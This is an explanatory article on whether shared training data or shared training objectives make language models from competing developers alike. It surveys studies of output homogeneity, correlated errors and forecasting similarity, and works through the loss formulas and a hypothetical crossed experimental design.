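# Why different AI models converge: training data versus training objectives

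## What does it mean to ask whether data or objectives make AI models alike?

A large language model is a program that learns, from trillions of words of text, to predict how a text continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies build such models separately and in competition, and most of them publish little about how. Their models still tend to give similar answers, and there are two main explanations. The models may be alike because they learn from the same material, largely the public web, or because their developers train them towards the same objectives. In the second case, two models trained on entirely different text would still come out similar.

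For a 2025 forum post, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke. All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Asked for their number one fact about the ocean, all three chose the oxygen it produces, though two of them had listed other candidates in their reasoning text. But there was only one repeat, about skeletons, among five more jokes from each model. The pattern has persisted in later models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

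Replies to the post offered explanations of both kinds, and the joke alone isn't enough evidence to choose between them. One was that somebody may have published a conversation in which a chatbot told the atoms joke, and later models learned from that page how a chatbot responds to such a request. The cause would then be the data. Another reply suggested "convergent evolution" towards whatever the least demanding human rater finds funny, which would make the objective the cause, since this part of training pushes models towards responses that raters approve of. The same reply added that developers train on the outputs of each other's models and on the same public datasets, which is why Grok, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes say that OpenAI trained them.

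### The dispute

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview of November 2025, put the puzzle in general form. Why are models so similar when totally different companies release them, and train them on potentially non-overlapping datasets? Sutskever, a co-author of several of the papers that founded modern deep learning and now head of the company SSI, began by doubting the premise: the datasets may overlap more than it seems. He then gave a diagnosis. Pretrained models are "pretty much the same because they pre-train on the same data", and differences begin to emerge in reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, where each company makes its own choices. (He went on to say that competition between agents could create an incentive to differ.)

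This is an informed opinion, and he cited no experiment for it in the interview. It is also in tension with another of his remarks to Patel, that companies probably design their reinforcement learning tasks with public benchmarks in mind because they want to look good on them. If they all look at the same benchmarks, post-training might make models more similar about as much as it makes them different.

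James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (June 2023) is an earlier and blunter statement of the view that data decides everything. After nearly a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker wrote that any model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point if the dataset is the same. He saw architecture, optimiser and settings only as ways of applying computing power to approximating the dataset. His examples came from image generation, where two quite different network designs produced the same images, as did two different methods of generating them. The claim is now dated because all the systems in his examples were trained to reproduce the distribution of their training data. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, and by late 2025 Sutskever was relaying talk that companies were spending more computing power on it than on pretraining.

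The rival view is that models trained on similar objectives converge even when their data differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They treat every training example and every task as a constraint, so a model trained on enough of them has few ways to satisfy them all. They go further than this view requires, since they expect convergence even between networks that differ in both data and objectives.

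Whether data or objectives make models alike is a separate question from which stage of training makes them alike. Sutskever attributes the similarity to the data used in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also trace it to pretraining, but suspect the objective. Liwei Jiang, who led a large study of chatbot similarity, blames the later step that fits answers to human preferences, according to KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’*. Evidence that similarity starts in pretraining doesn't by itself favour the data, because nearly every developer also uses the same pretraining objective.

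The answer matters to anyone who combines models. Taking a vote among several models, or using one to check another, adds little protection if they all fail on the same items. Someone who wants models that fail on different items needs to know whether to look for different training data or different training objectives.

### What is data and what is objective at each stage

Most developers don't disclose how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a model with 32 billion parameters and a smaller one, which makes these models convenient to study.

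Pretraining comes first. The data is a corpus of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web crawls, with academic PDFs and other sources mixed in. The objective is next-token prediction. For each position $t$ in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that in fact came next, and training pushes down the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

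where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Averaged over the process that generated the corpus, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of text to the model's. The constant depends only on the text. A model that drives the rest to zero has reproduced the distribution of its data exactly, and so has every other model that manages it on the same data. In that ideal limit Betker is right about prediction. Real models stop well short of it, and what they do with the remaining error is where architecture, optimiser and chance come in.

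Olmo 3 then goes through a shorter "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, which uses the same loss on more selective data. This data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has been trained on a good deal of text in the format of an assistant before any official post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to imitate examples, but the examples are now prompts paired with good answers, about 2.3 million of them for Olmo 3's reasoning model. Other models wrote many of the answers, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both from Chinese companies. This practice, called distillation, can directly make one company's model resemble another's. The Olmo team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers, which removes the giveaway introductions from the forum thread but presumably leaves the teacher model's habits.

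Preference optimisation needs pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes down

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before this stage, so $\Delta(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For the reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs, with chosen answers from a strong Qwen model and rejected answers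 from a very weak one. They also report that further SFT on reasoning text from the strong Qwen model made Olmo 3 worse, while training it to prefer such text over the weak model's answers made it better. The objective changed, but the pairs also added a second set of texts, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to roughly 100,000 prompts, and training raises their expected reward. For mathematics, the reward is 1 if a program finds the answer equal to the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, it comes from running tests, and for open-ended chat, another Qwen model gives a score between 0 and 1. The best possible policy is whichever scores highest, regardless of the corpus. But the corpus still affects what the model learns, because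 training can reinforce only answers that the earlier stages made reasonably likely. The method samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer fails.

### Where the line blurs

Preference data is hard to classify as either data or objective. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the preferences serve as a proxy for the missing loss function, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a developer keeps every prompt and answer but swaps the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The training formula is unchanged, but the model now learns to favor the answers people rejected. The swap could be described about equally well as a change of data or a change of objective.

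Teacher answers have the same double character, and here there is a short proof. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, starts from a reward $R(y)$ that is 1 for an approved answer and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers. If the answers come from a fixed source $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, such as a teacher model, one can reweight them to get the same quantity, provided the source could have produced anything that the model produces:

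$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

For every positive number $u$ it holds that $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Putting the ratio in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant},$$

and the first term on the right is ordinary SFT on the approved answers, up to scale. So imitating a filtered dataset pushes up a lower bound on a reward, and whoever does the filtering has chosen that reward. The Olmo team did this quite literally for code, drawing up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B and keeping those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

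Researchers therefore have to choose where to draw the line between data and objective, and they don't all draw it in the same place. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) built a set of images that each show a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, from identical pictures, so the labels count as part of the objective, which seems sensible. But the paper also defines a task as a "specific type of data that the model is trained to process", so it counts next-token prediction on Shakespeare and on computer code as two tasks. Most people would call that one objective and two corpora. It helps to check what an experiment held fixed before counting its result as evidence for either side.

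"Different data" needs the same care, because corpora can differ to different degrees. Two corpora can share documents, as they will when both draw on Common Crawl, the public archive of the web. They can also share no documents but still be samples of the same web, or differ in kind and have only the world they describe in common. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares models from four competing developers whose corpora are nominally separate, and finds that they misjudge the same features of the world's writing systems in the same direction. It attributes these shared errors to the web text that all the models draw on. For Patel's question, such corpora are non-overlapping only in a weak sense.

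### Alike in what sense

Models can be alike in their internal representations or in their outputs. A representation is a long vector of internal activations that a model computes for each input, and researchers usually compare two models by checking whether they place the same inputs close together. If eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "oak" are the same in both models, the mutual nearest-neighbour score for that word is 0.8. This score doesn't show which tree either model would name when asked. Huh and colleagues make a claim about representations, while Patel's puzzle concerns outputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that language models have similar representations but still reason differently.

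*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) draws a further distinction for outputs, between one model repeating itself and different models resembling each other. Suppose model A tells joke $j$ with probability $p_j$, and model B tells it with probability $q_j$. Two requests to A produce the same joke with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$, which measures within-model repetition. One request to each model produces the same joke with probability $\sum_j p_j q_j$, which measures between-model similarity. If A always tells the atoms joke and B always tells the skeleton joke, each repeats itself every time and they never match. If both choose evenly among the same hundred jokes, they match only 1% of the time, even though their probabilities are identical.

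The match rate between A and B can never exceed the geometric mean of their repetition rates, so models can match often only if they are repetitive. A training stage that merely narrows each model's answers can therefore make models match more often, even if it brings their underlying preferences no closer. All this assumes that one can tell when two answers are the same. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2025) points out in *Are all LLMs the same?* that this is hard with free text, because there are countless ways to express the same meaning.

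### The experiment that would settle it

The clean test is a crossed design, in which models are trained on all four combinations of two objectives and two corpora that differ in kind. Repeating each combination with, say, five random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's initial weights and the order of its training data) gives 20 models and 190 pairs to compare. Every pair falls into one row of the table below. All the scores are invented; 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

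| Pair of models (invented scores) | Both matter | Only the corpus matters | Only the objective matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, same objective, different seed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same corpus, different objective | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Different corpus, same objective | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Different corpus, different objective | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Betker's claim predicts the middle column of scores, and the strongest form of the rival claim predicts the last. In the "both matter" column, the data effect, which is the drop in score when the corpus changes, is 0.30 when the objective stays the same (0.90 against 0.60) but only 0.20 when the objective differs (0.70 against 0.50). The objective effect is 0.20 with a shared corpus and 0.10 without one. The 0.10 difference in each effect is an interaction, meaning that a shared objective raises similarity more for models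 that also share a corpus. With an interaction of any size, there is no single answer to how much of the similarity is due to data, and an experiment that varies only one factor can't detect the interaction.

The similarity of 0.50 in the bottom row, between models that share neither corpus nor objective, might come from a common architecture or, as Huh and colleagues would say, from both corpora describing the same world. Untrained networks are a useful control here. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, scored as more alike with random weights than after training.

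Each combination needs several random seeds because chance alone makes models differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seed and found that their predictions became more alike for frequent words and function words, while for other tokens they could end up further apart than at the start of training. With only one model per combination, a difference caused by the seed could be mistaken for an effect of the corpus.

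Nobody appears to have run the full design on large language models, partly because of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that a single pass through the 32-billion-parameter recipe costs about $2.75 million in computing, so 20 passes would cost about $55 million. Applying two kinds of post-training to one base model would be much cheaper, because pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days. But the two models would then share a starting point as well as a corpus, so the comparison would overstate the corpus's effect.

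Existing studies cover parts of the design. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes new models in three architectures, with six seeds each, all trained on one corpus with one objective. A 2026 conference talk, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes models of 1.7 billion parameters that differ in seed, data order or subset of the data and grow more alike during training. Li and colleagues come closest, since they vary the overlap in both data and task, with ten seeds for images and six for text. They find that both kinds of overlap raise similarity, in networks far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and only between models of the same architecture.

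## How alike are the outputs of today's language models?

Requests with no right answer are a good test of how similar models are, because the models have no correct answer to converge on. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. The sampling settings allowed randomness, so a model could answer the same request differently each time.

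Matches are hard to count in free text, so the study measures embedding similarity. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Answers from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from competing companies in China and the United States, reached 0.81. When asked to describe slim phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and several other identical phrases. Answers from the same model were even more alike. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

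### The baseline problem

A score of 0.8 looks very high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for pairs of answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline is far too low. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air, for example, share no topic, vocabulary or format. Answers to the same question will be more alike than that if they stay on topic, whether people or models write them.

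They therefore took the original answers of 43 of the models and measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea both by clustering the vectors and by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the texts. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels. So the bottom of the between-model range, 0.71, is about what two models would score if their ideas always differed. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8.

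Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request have a cosine similarity above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas. But those pairs come from one model answering repeatedly, so the higher rate is evidence of repetition within a model. Between different models, the margin over the floor of 0.70 to 0.72 is roughly 0.1 at most. It's hard to say how many shared ideas that margin represents, because Schaeffer and colleagues find that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea.

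Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas in models' metaphors for time, the original study's main illustration. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In new answers from 15 more recent models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5%, the weaver in 13.6%, and 35 other images, most of them rare. In the original answers they had access to, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The two-cluster description was therefore inaccurate, but the answers were still heavily concentrated on one image. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most other topics would have made a weaker illustration.

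Another of the original measurements has no human baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar to each other came from about 8 of the 25 models. If each model kept to its own kind of answer, the count would be 1. If the models were interchangeable, each would have about a $0.96^{50}$, or 13%, chance of being missing from 50 random draws, so about 22 models would appear. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody knows what count 25 independent human writers would produce.

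A claim that models' outputs are homogeneous therefore requires comparing them with answers to the same request that differ in substance, and with people's answers to that request. The human comparison matters because people also repeat each other. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so models that favour it may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced human answers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

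Other studies compare models' answers with people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble each other much more than people's do, even after controlling for how the answers are structured. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in 13 languages. They gave 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 390 requests from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About three people had answered each request.

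Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages and in 245 of the 253 pairs of models. All eight exceptions included at least one of two very small models whose text is often incoherent outside English. People were more alike than models only in Basque. Most of the models translate poorly into Basque, and incoherent text lowers similarity scores, so the models' lower similarity in that language may not reflect real variety.

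This is better evidence of between-model similarity than a comparison with unrelated requests, but the gap of 0.093 may partly reflect format. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the researchers checked the effect of length only for within-model repetition. They also found that a model repeats itself more, relative to people, in languages it translates into well. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language, a rough measure of how much text it has, didn't reliably predict this repetition once they accounted for the model's competence.

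### Similar content in different packaging

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, question what an embedding score measures. In one of their examples, two explanations of what a linear graph is score 0.852, although their definitions contradict each other. In one, the end points have a single connection, and in the other every point has two, which would describe a ring. One answer is also far longer, with headings and formulas. Three people rated the pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Across 90 such pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of similarity in meaning and had no significant relation to ratings of similarity in form. Matching the two answers sentence by sentence correlated better with the ratings of meaning, at 0.61.

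The researchers therefore measured 25 properties of the answers, from wording and grammar to headings and emotional tone. They compared 18 models on 279 requests, with at least 30 answers from each model to each request. For every property they calculated three average distances. $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between two answers by the same model to the same request, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance when the two answers come from different models. $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. They combine the three into one score:

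$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

If $N$ is 1, switching to another model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If $N$ is 0, two models' answers to one request are as far apart as two random answers. With distance defined as 1 minus embedding similarity, the score is

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.905,$$

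the highest of all 25. A selection of the others shows how much the result depends on the property:

| Property of the answer | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (as a distance) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
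| Overlap in short word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

A stock opening is a phrase like "Great question!", and a stock closing is an offer of further help. For yes-or-no features like these, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the feature. For stock openings, it is 6.8% when both answers come from the same model and 32.4% when they come from different models, which is nearly as high as for random pairs. So models tend to choose the same themes but present them in their own habitual ways.

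A score near 0 for openings shows that the habit follows the model and not the request, but it doesn't show how much the models differ. Suppose a habit depends only on the model. One random pair in 18 comes from a single model, so $D_{\text{random}}$ is slightly below $D_{\text{inter}}$ and $N = -1/17$, whether the models differ a lot or a little. Qiu and colleagues treat $N$ as a ranking and publish the raw distances beside it.

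The 0.905, for its part, has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because most random pairs answer unrelated requests. Their floor for different ideas corresponds to a distance of about 0.29. Putting that in place of 0.895 gives

$$\frac{0.29 - 0.176}{0.29 - 0.101} \approx 0.60.$$

The two studies used different embedding models, so this figure is only illustrative. Still, it suggests that a stricter baseline would leave substantial similarity in content, but much less than 0.905 implies.

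### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of everyday objects. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different providers within each. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended requests it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that developers with many releases didn't drive the result, the researchers picked one model per family at random for each period and repeated this 1,000 times, and the trend was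 downward every time.

Qiu and colleagues also studied change over time in 15 open-weight models, using one release from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which confirms the basic observation. But between-model distance changed significantly on 21 of their 25 metrics, and it grew on 14 of those. Sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, differences in vocabulary richness by 78%, and differences in stock closings by 169%, while differences in list use shrank by 40%. Over the same years, answers from the same model moved closer together on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed.

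The two teams agree that embedding distance has fallen but interpret the fall differently. Patel and colleagues think the models may be converging in creative substance. Qiu and colleagues think that embedding scores increasingly overstate how alike models are, and that each model repeats itself more.

Their within-model figures suggest another explanation for the Duke result, since models that only become more repetitive can also match each other more often. Patel and colleagues collected one answer from each model per request, so their data can't distinguish this from a real change in what models prefer.

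The count of 14 out of 21 isn't decisive either, because it counts a stock closing as much as the content of the answer. Some of the largest increases are in features only weakly related to people's judgements of similarity. The rise in sentence-by-sentence distance looks more important, but differences in length also grew by 31.5%, and a much longer answer will contain more sentences with no counterpart in the shorter one. At most, both datasets support the conclusion that models increasingly cover the same themes, each in its own more fixed manner. It is still unclear whether their specific ideas are converging.

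### Wrong in the same way

Questions with a right answer need a different measure, because good models agree whenever they are both correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on Stanford's public HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

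More accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors rises by 13.5 percentage points, while sharing a developer adds only 2.2. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy adds less (5.0 points) than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6).

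Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach the same conclusion with a measure that discounts agreement due to accuracy alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models pick the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the observed pair and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each get 70% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$ of the questions. If they actually agree on 70%, then $\kappa = 0.18/0.48 = 0.375$. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The average $\kappa$ rose clearly with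 accuracy.

Goel and colleagues tested whether better models make more similar errors because they miss only the hardest questions, on which all models may choose the same wrong option. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the similarity. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making an identical error, and such items make up a growing share of the remaining "errors" as accuracy rises. The rise in similar errors is probably real, but some of it could come from the tests.

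Later work finds the same pattern in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicts about half as many. With so few problems, a few errors in the answer key would change this comparison.

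It's less clear how much choosing models from different families helps. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for order-of-magnitude estimates. With the influence of extreme values limited, the models' average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65, and the correlation was not distinguishably higher between models from the same family than between models from different families.

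Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, do find a difference. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The paper also gives a formula for the practical effect. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

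$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of the false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of the claims. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 3.3%, and 0.36 raises it to 4.2%. Most of the increase therefore remains when the two models come from different families. In the data, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families.

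### A high correlation in forecasting

The highest similarity figures for competing commercial models come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

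But the size of these correlations is misleading. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models in a pair face the same outcome, and this alone makes their errors move together. One can work out by how much for two well-calibrated forecasters who have nothing else in common. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be their average squared errors (Brier scores) and $v$ the variance of the outcome. Between questions that resolve no and questions that resolve yes, a calibrated forecaster's average error shifts by $B/v$. Both forecasters shift in the same direction, so their errors have covariance $B_1B_2/v$. Dividing by the standard deviations $\sqrt{B_1}$ and $\sqrt{B_2}$ gives

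$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sqrt{B_1 B_2}}{v}.$$

If half of the questions resolve yes, $v$ is 0.25. The three models had Brier scores of 0.183 (GPT-4o), 0.161 (Claude) and 0.182 (Gemini).

| Pair | Reported error correlation | Expected from the shared outcome alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The expected values are rough because the models weren't perfectly calibrated and the share of yes outcomes may not be half. Even so, most of the reported correlation could arise without any shared mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is simpler and better evidence of a common bias.

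### Why these surveys can't separate data from objective

All of these studies compare models as their developers released them. Two such models differ in corpus, post-training data, rewards and architecture at once, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they overlap in each. In a crossed design, researchers would know which factors a pair of models shares. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An undisclosed common origin seems more likely than coincidence, and less extreme cases would be harder to spot.

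Errors are less correlated across model families than within them, but models from the same developer usually share training text, teacher models, reward design and staff, so the comparison doesn't identify which of these matters. The link between accuracy and similarity doesn't separate data from objectives either, because both explanations predict it. Better models may be more alike because they absorb more of the same corpus, including its misconceptions, or because they satisfy more of the demands of a shared objective and have fewer ways left to differ. Goel and colleagues find a stronger trend in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but that training adds new examples and, in many cases, a new objective.

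Comparing outputs across languages doesn't isolate the effect of training data. A Japanese corpus and an English one share few sentences, but a multilingual model learns all its languages in one set of weights and can bring what it learned from English text into a Japanese answer. Davey and colleagues varied neither the training data nor the alignment of any model, and they say their results don't establish a cause. The cause of the trend over time is also unclear, because Patel and colleagues can't exclude distillation, shared data or common training techniques, all of which may have changed between 2023 and 2026.

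One finding in Spiro's study hints that training data makes models alike. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The correlation is based on only five topic categories and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models can also pick up human biases from the people who rate their answers during post-training, in which case the training objective would be rewarding those biases.

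## Why might similar training pressure produce similar models from different data?

Nearly every developer pretrains models with the same objective, next-token prediction. That objective alone could make models similar only if it pushed those trained on different data towards the same result. The loss formula shows how far it can do that.

Take one context, such as a half-finished sentence. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that token $x$ comes next in the text, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ splits the expected loss into two parts:

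$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero only for the ideal model, which has $q=p$.

Suppose a British and an American corpus both contain the words "she put the bags in the". In the British corpus, the next word is "boot" 80% of the time and "trunk" 20%. In the American one, it is "boot" 10% of the time and "trunk" 90%. A model that fits the British corpus perfectly has an average loss of 0.50 (in natural logarithms) when predicting this word in British text, which is the entropy of the British distribution. A model that fits the American corpus perfectly has a loss of 1.86 on the same text, and the extra 1.36 is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Both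 models have minimised the same loss function, each on its own corpus, and their predictions differ exactly as much as the corpora do.

So for a given objective, the data determine what an ideal learner would learn. Two corpora can still produce similar models if they share structure, as these two do in nearly everything except vocabulary. Real learners may also fall short of this ideal and lose the details in which their corpora differ. Anyone arguing that the objective makes models alike has to rely on one or both of these explanations.

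Real learners have a lot of room to depart from the ideal. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studied Pythia, a series of language models with a public training corpus. For a model without limits, the prediction that minimises the training loss matches how often each token followed that exact context in the corpus. But a context of 20 tokens or more rarely occurs twice, and Pythia's contexts run to 2,048 tokens. For about 99% of training examples, this prediction therefore puts all the probability on a single continuation. A model that matched these frequencies everywhere would have memorised its corpus. To be useful on new text, a model has to spread probability over continuations that didn't occur in training, and the corpus doesn't determine how it does so.

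Izzo tested a sample that deliberately overrepresented recurring contexts. On 20% of the sample, the models matched the counts almost perfectly, and the match generally improved with model size and training. On the rest, they departed from the counts, sometimes completely.

### Three pressures towards a shared solution

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why learners might fill this room in the same way.

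One possible reason is that few solutions work for many tasks at once. Next-token prediction is a large collection of tasks, since a model needs grammar, arithmetic and geography to predict all kinds of text well. A small puzzle shows how this could make models trained on separate data converge. One learner is told that $x+y=10$ and $x-y=2$, and another that $2x+y=16$ and $x+2y=14$. They share no equation, but both arrive at $x=6$ and $y=4$, because all four equations are true of the same two numbers. If the second learner's equations described a different pair of numbers, it would reach a different answer, and more equations about that pair would only confirm it. Convergence therefore requires constraints with a common solution, however many constraints there are. Medical records and legal contracts, for example, meet this condition only in part, since they share English grammar but little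 subject matter.

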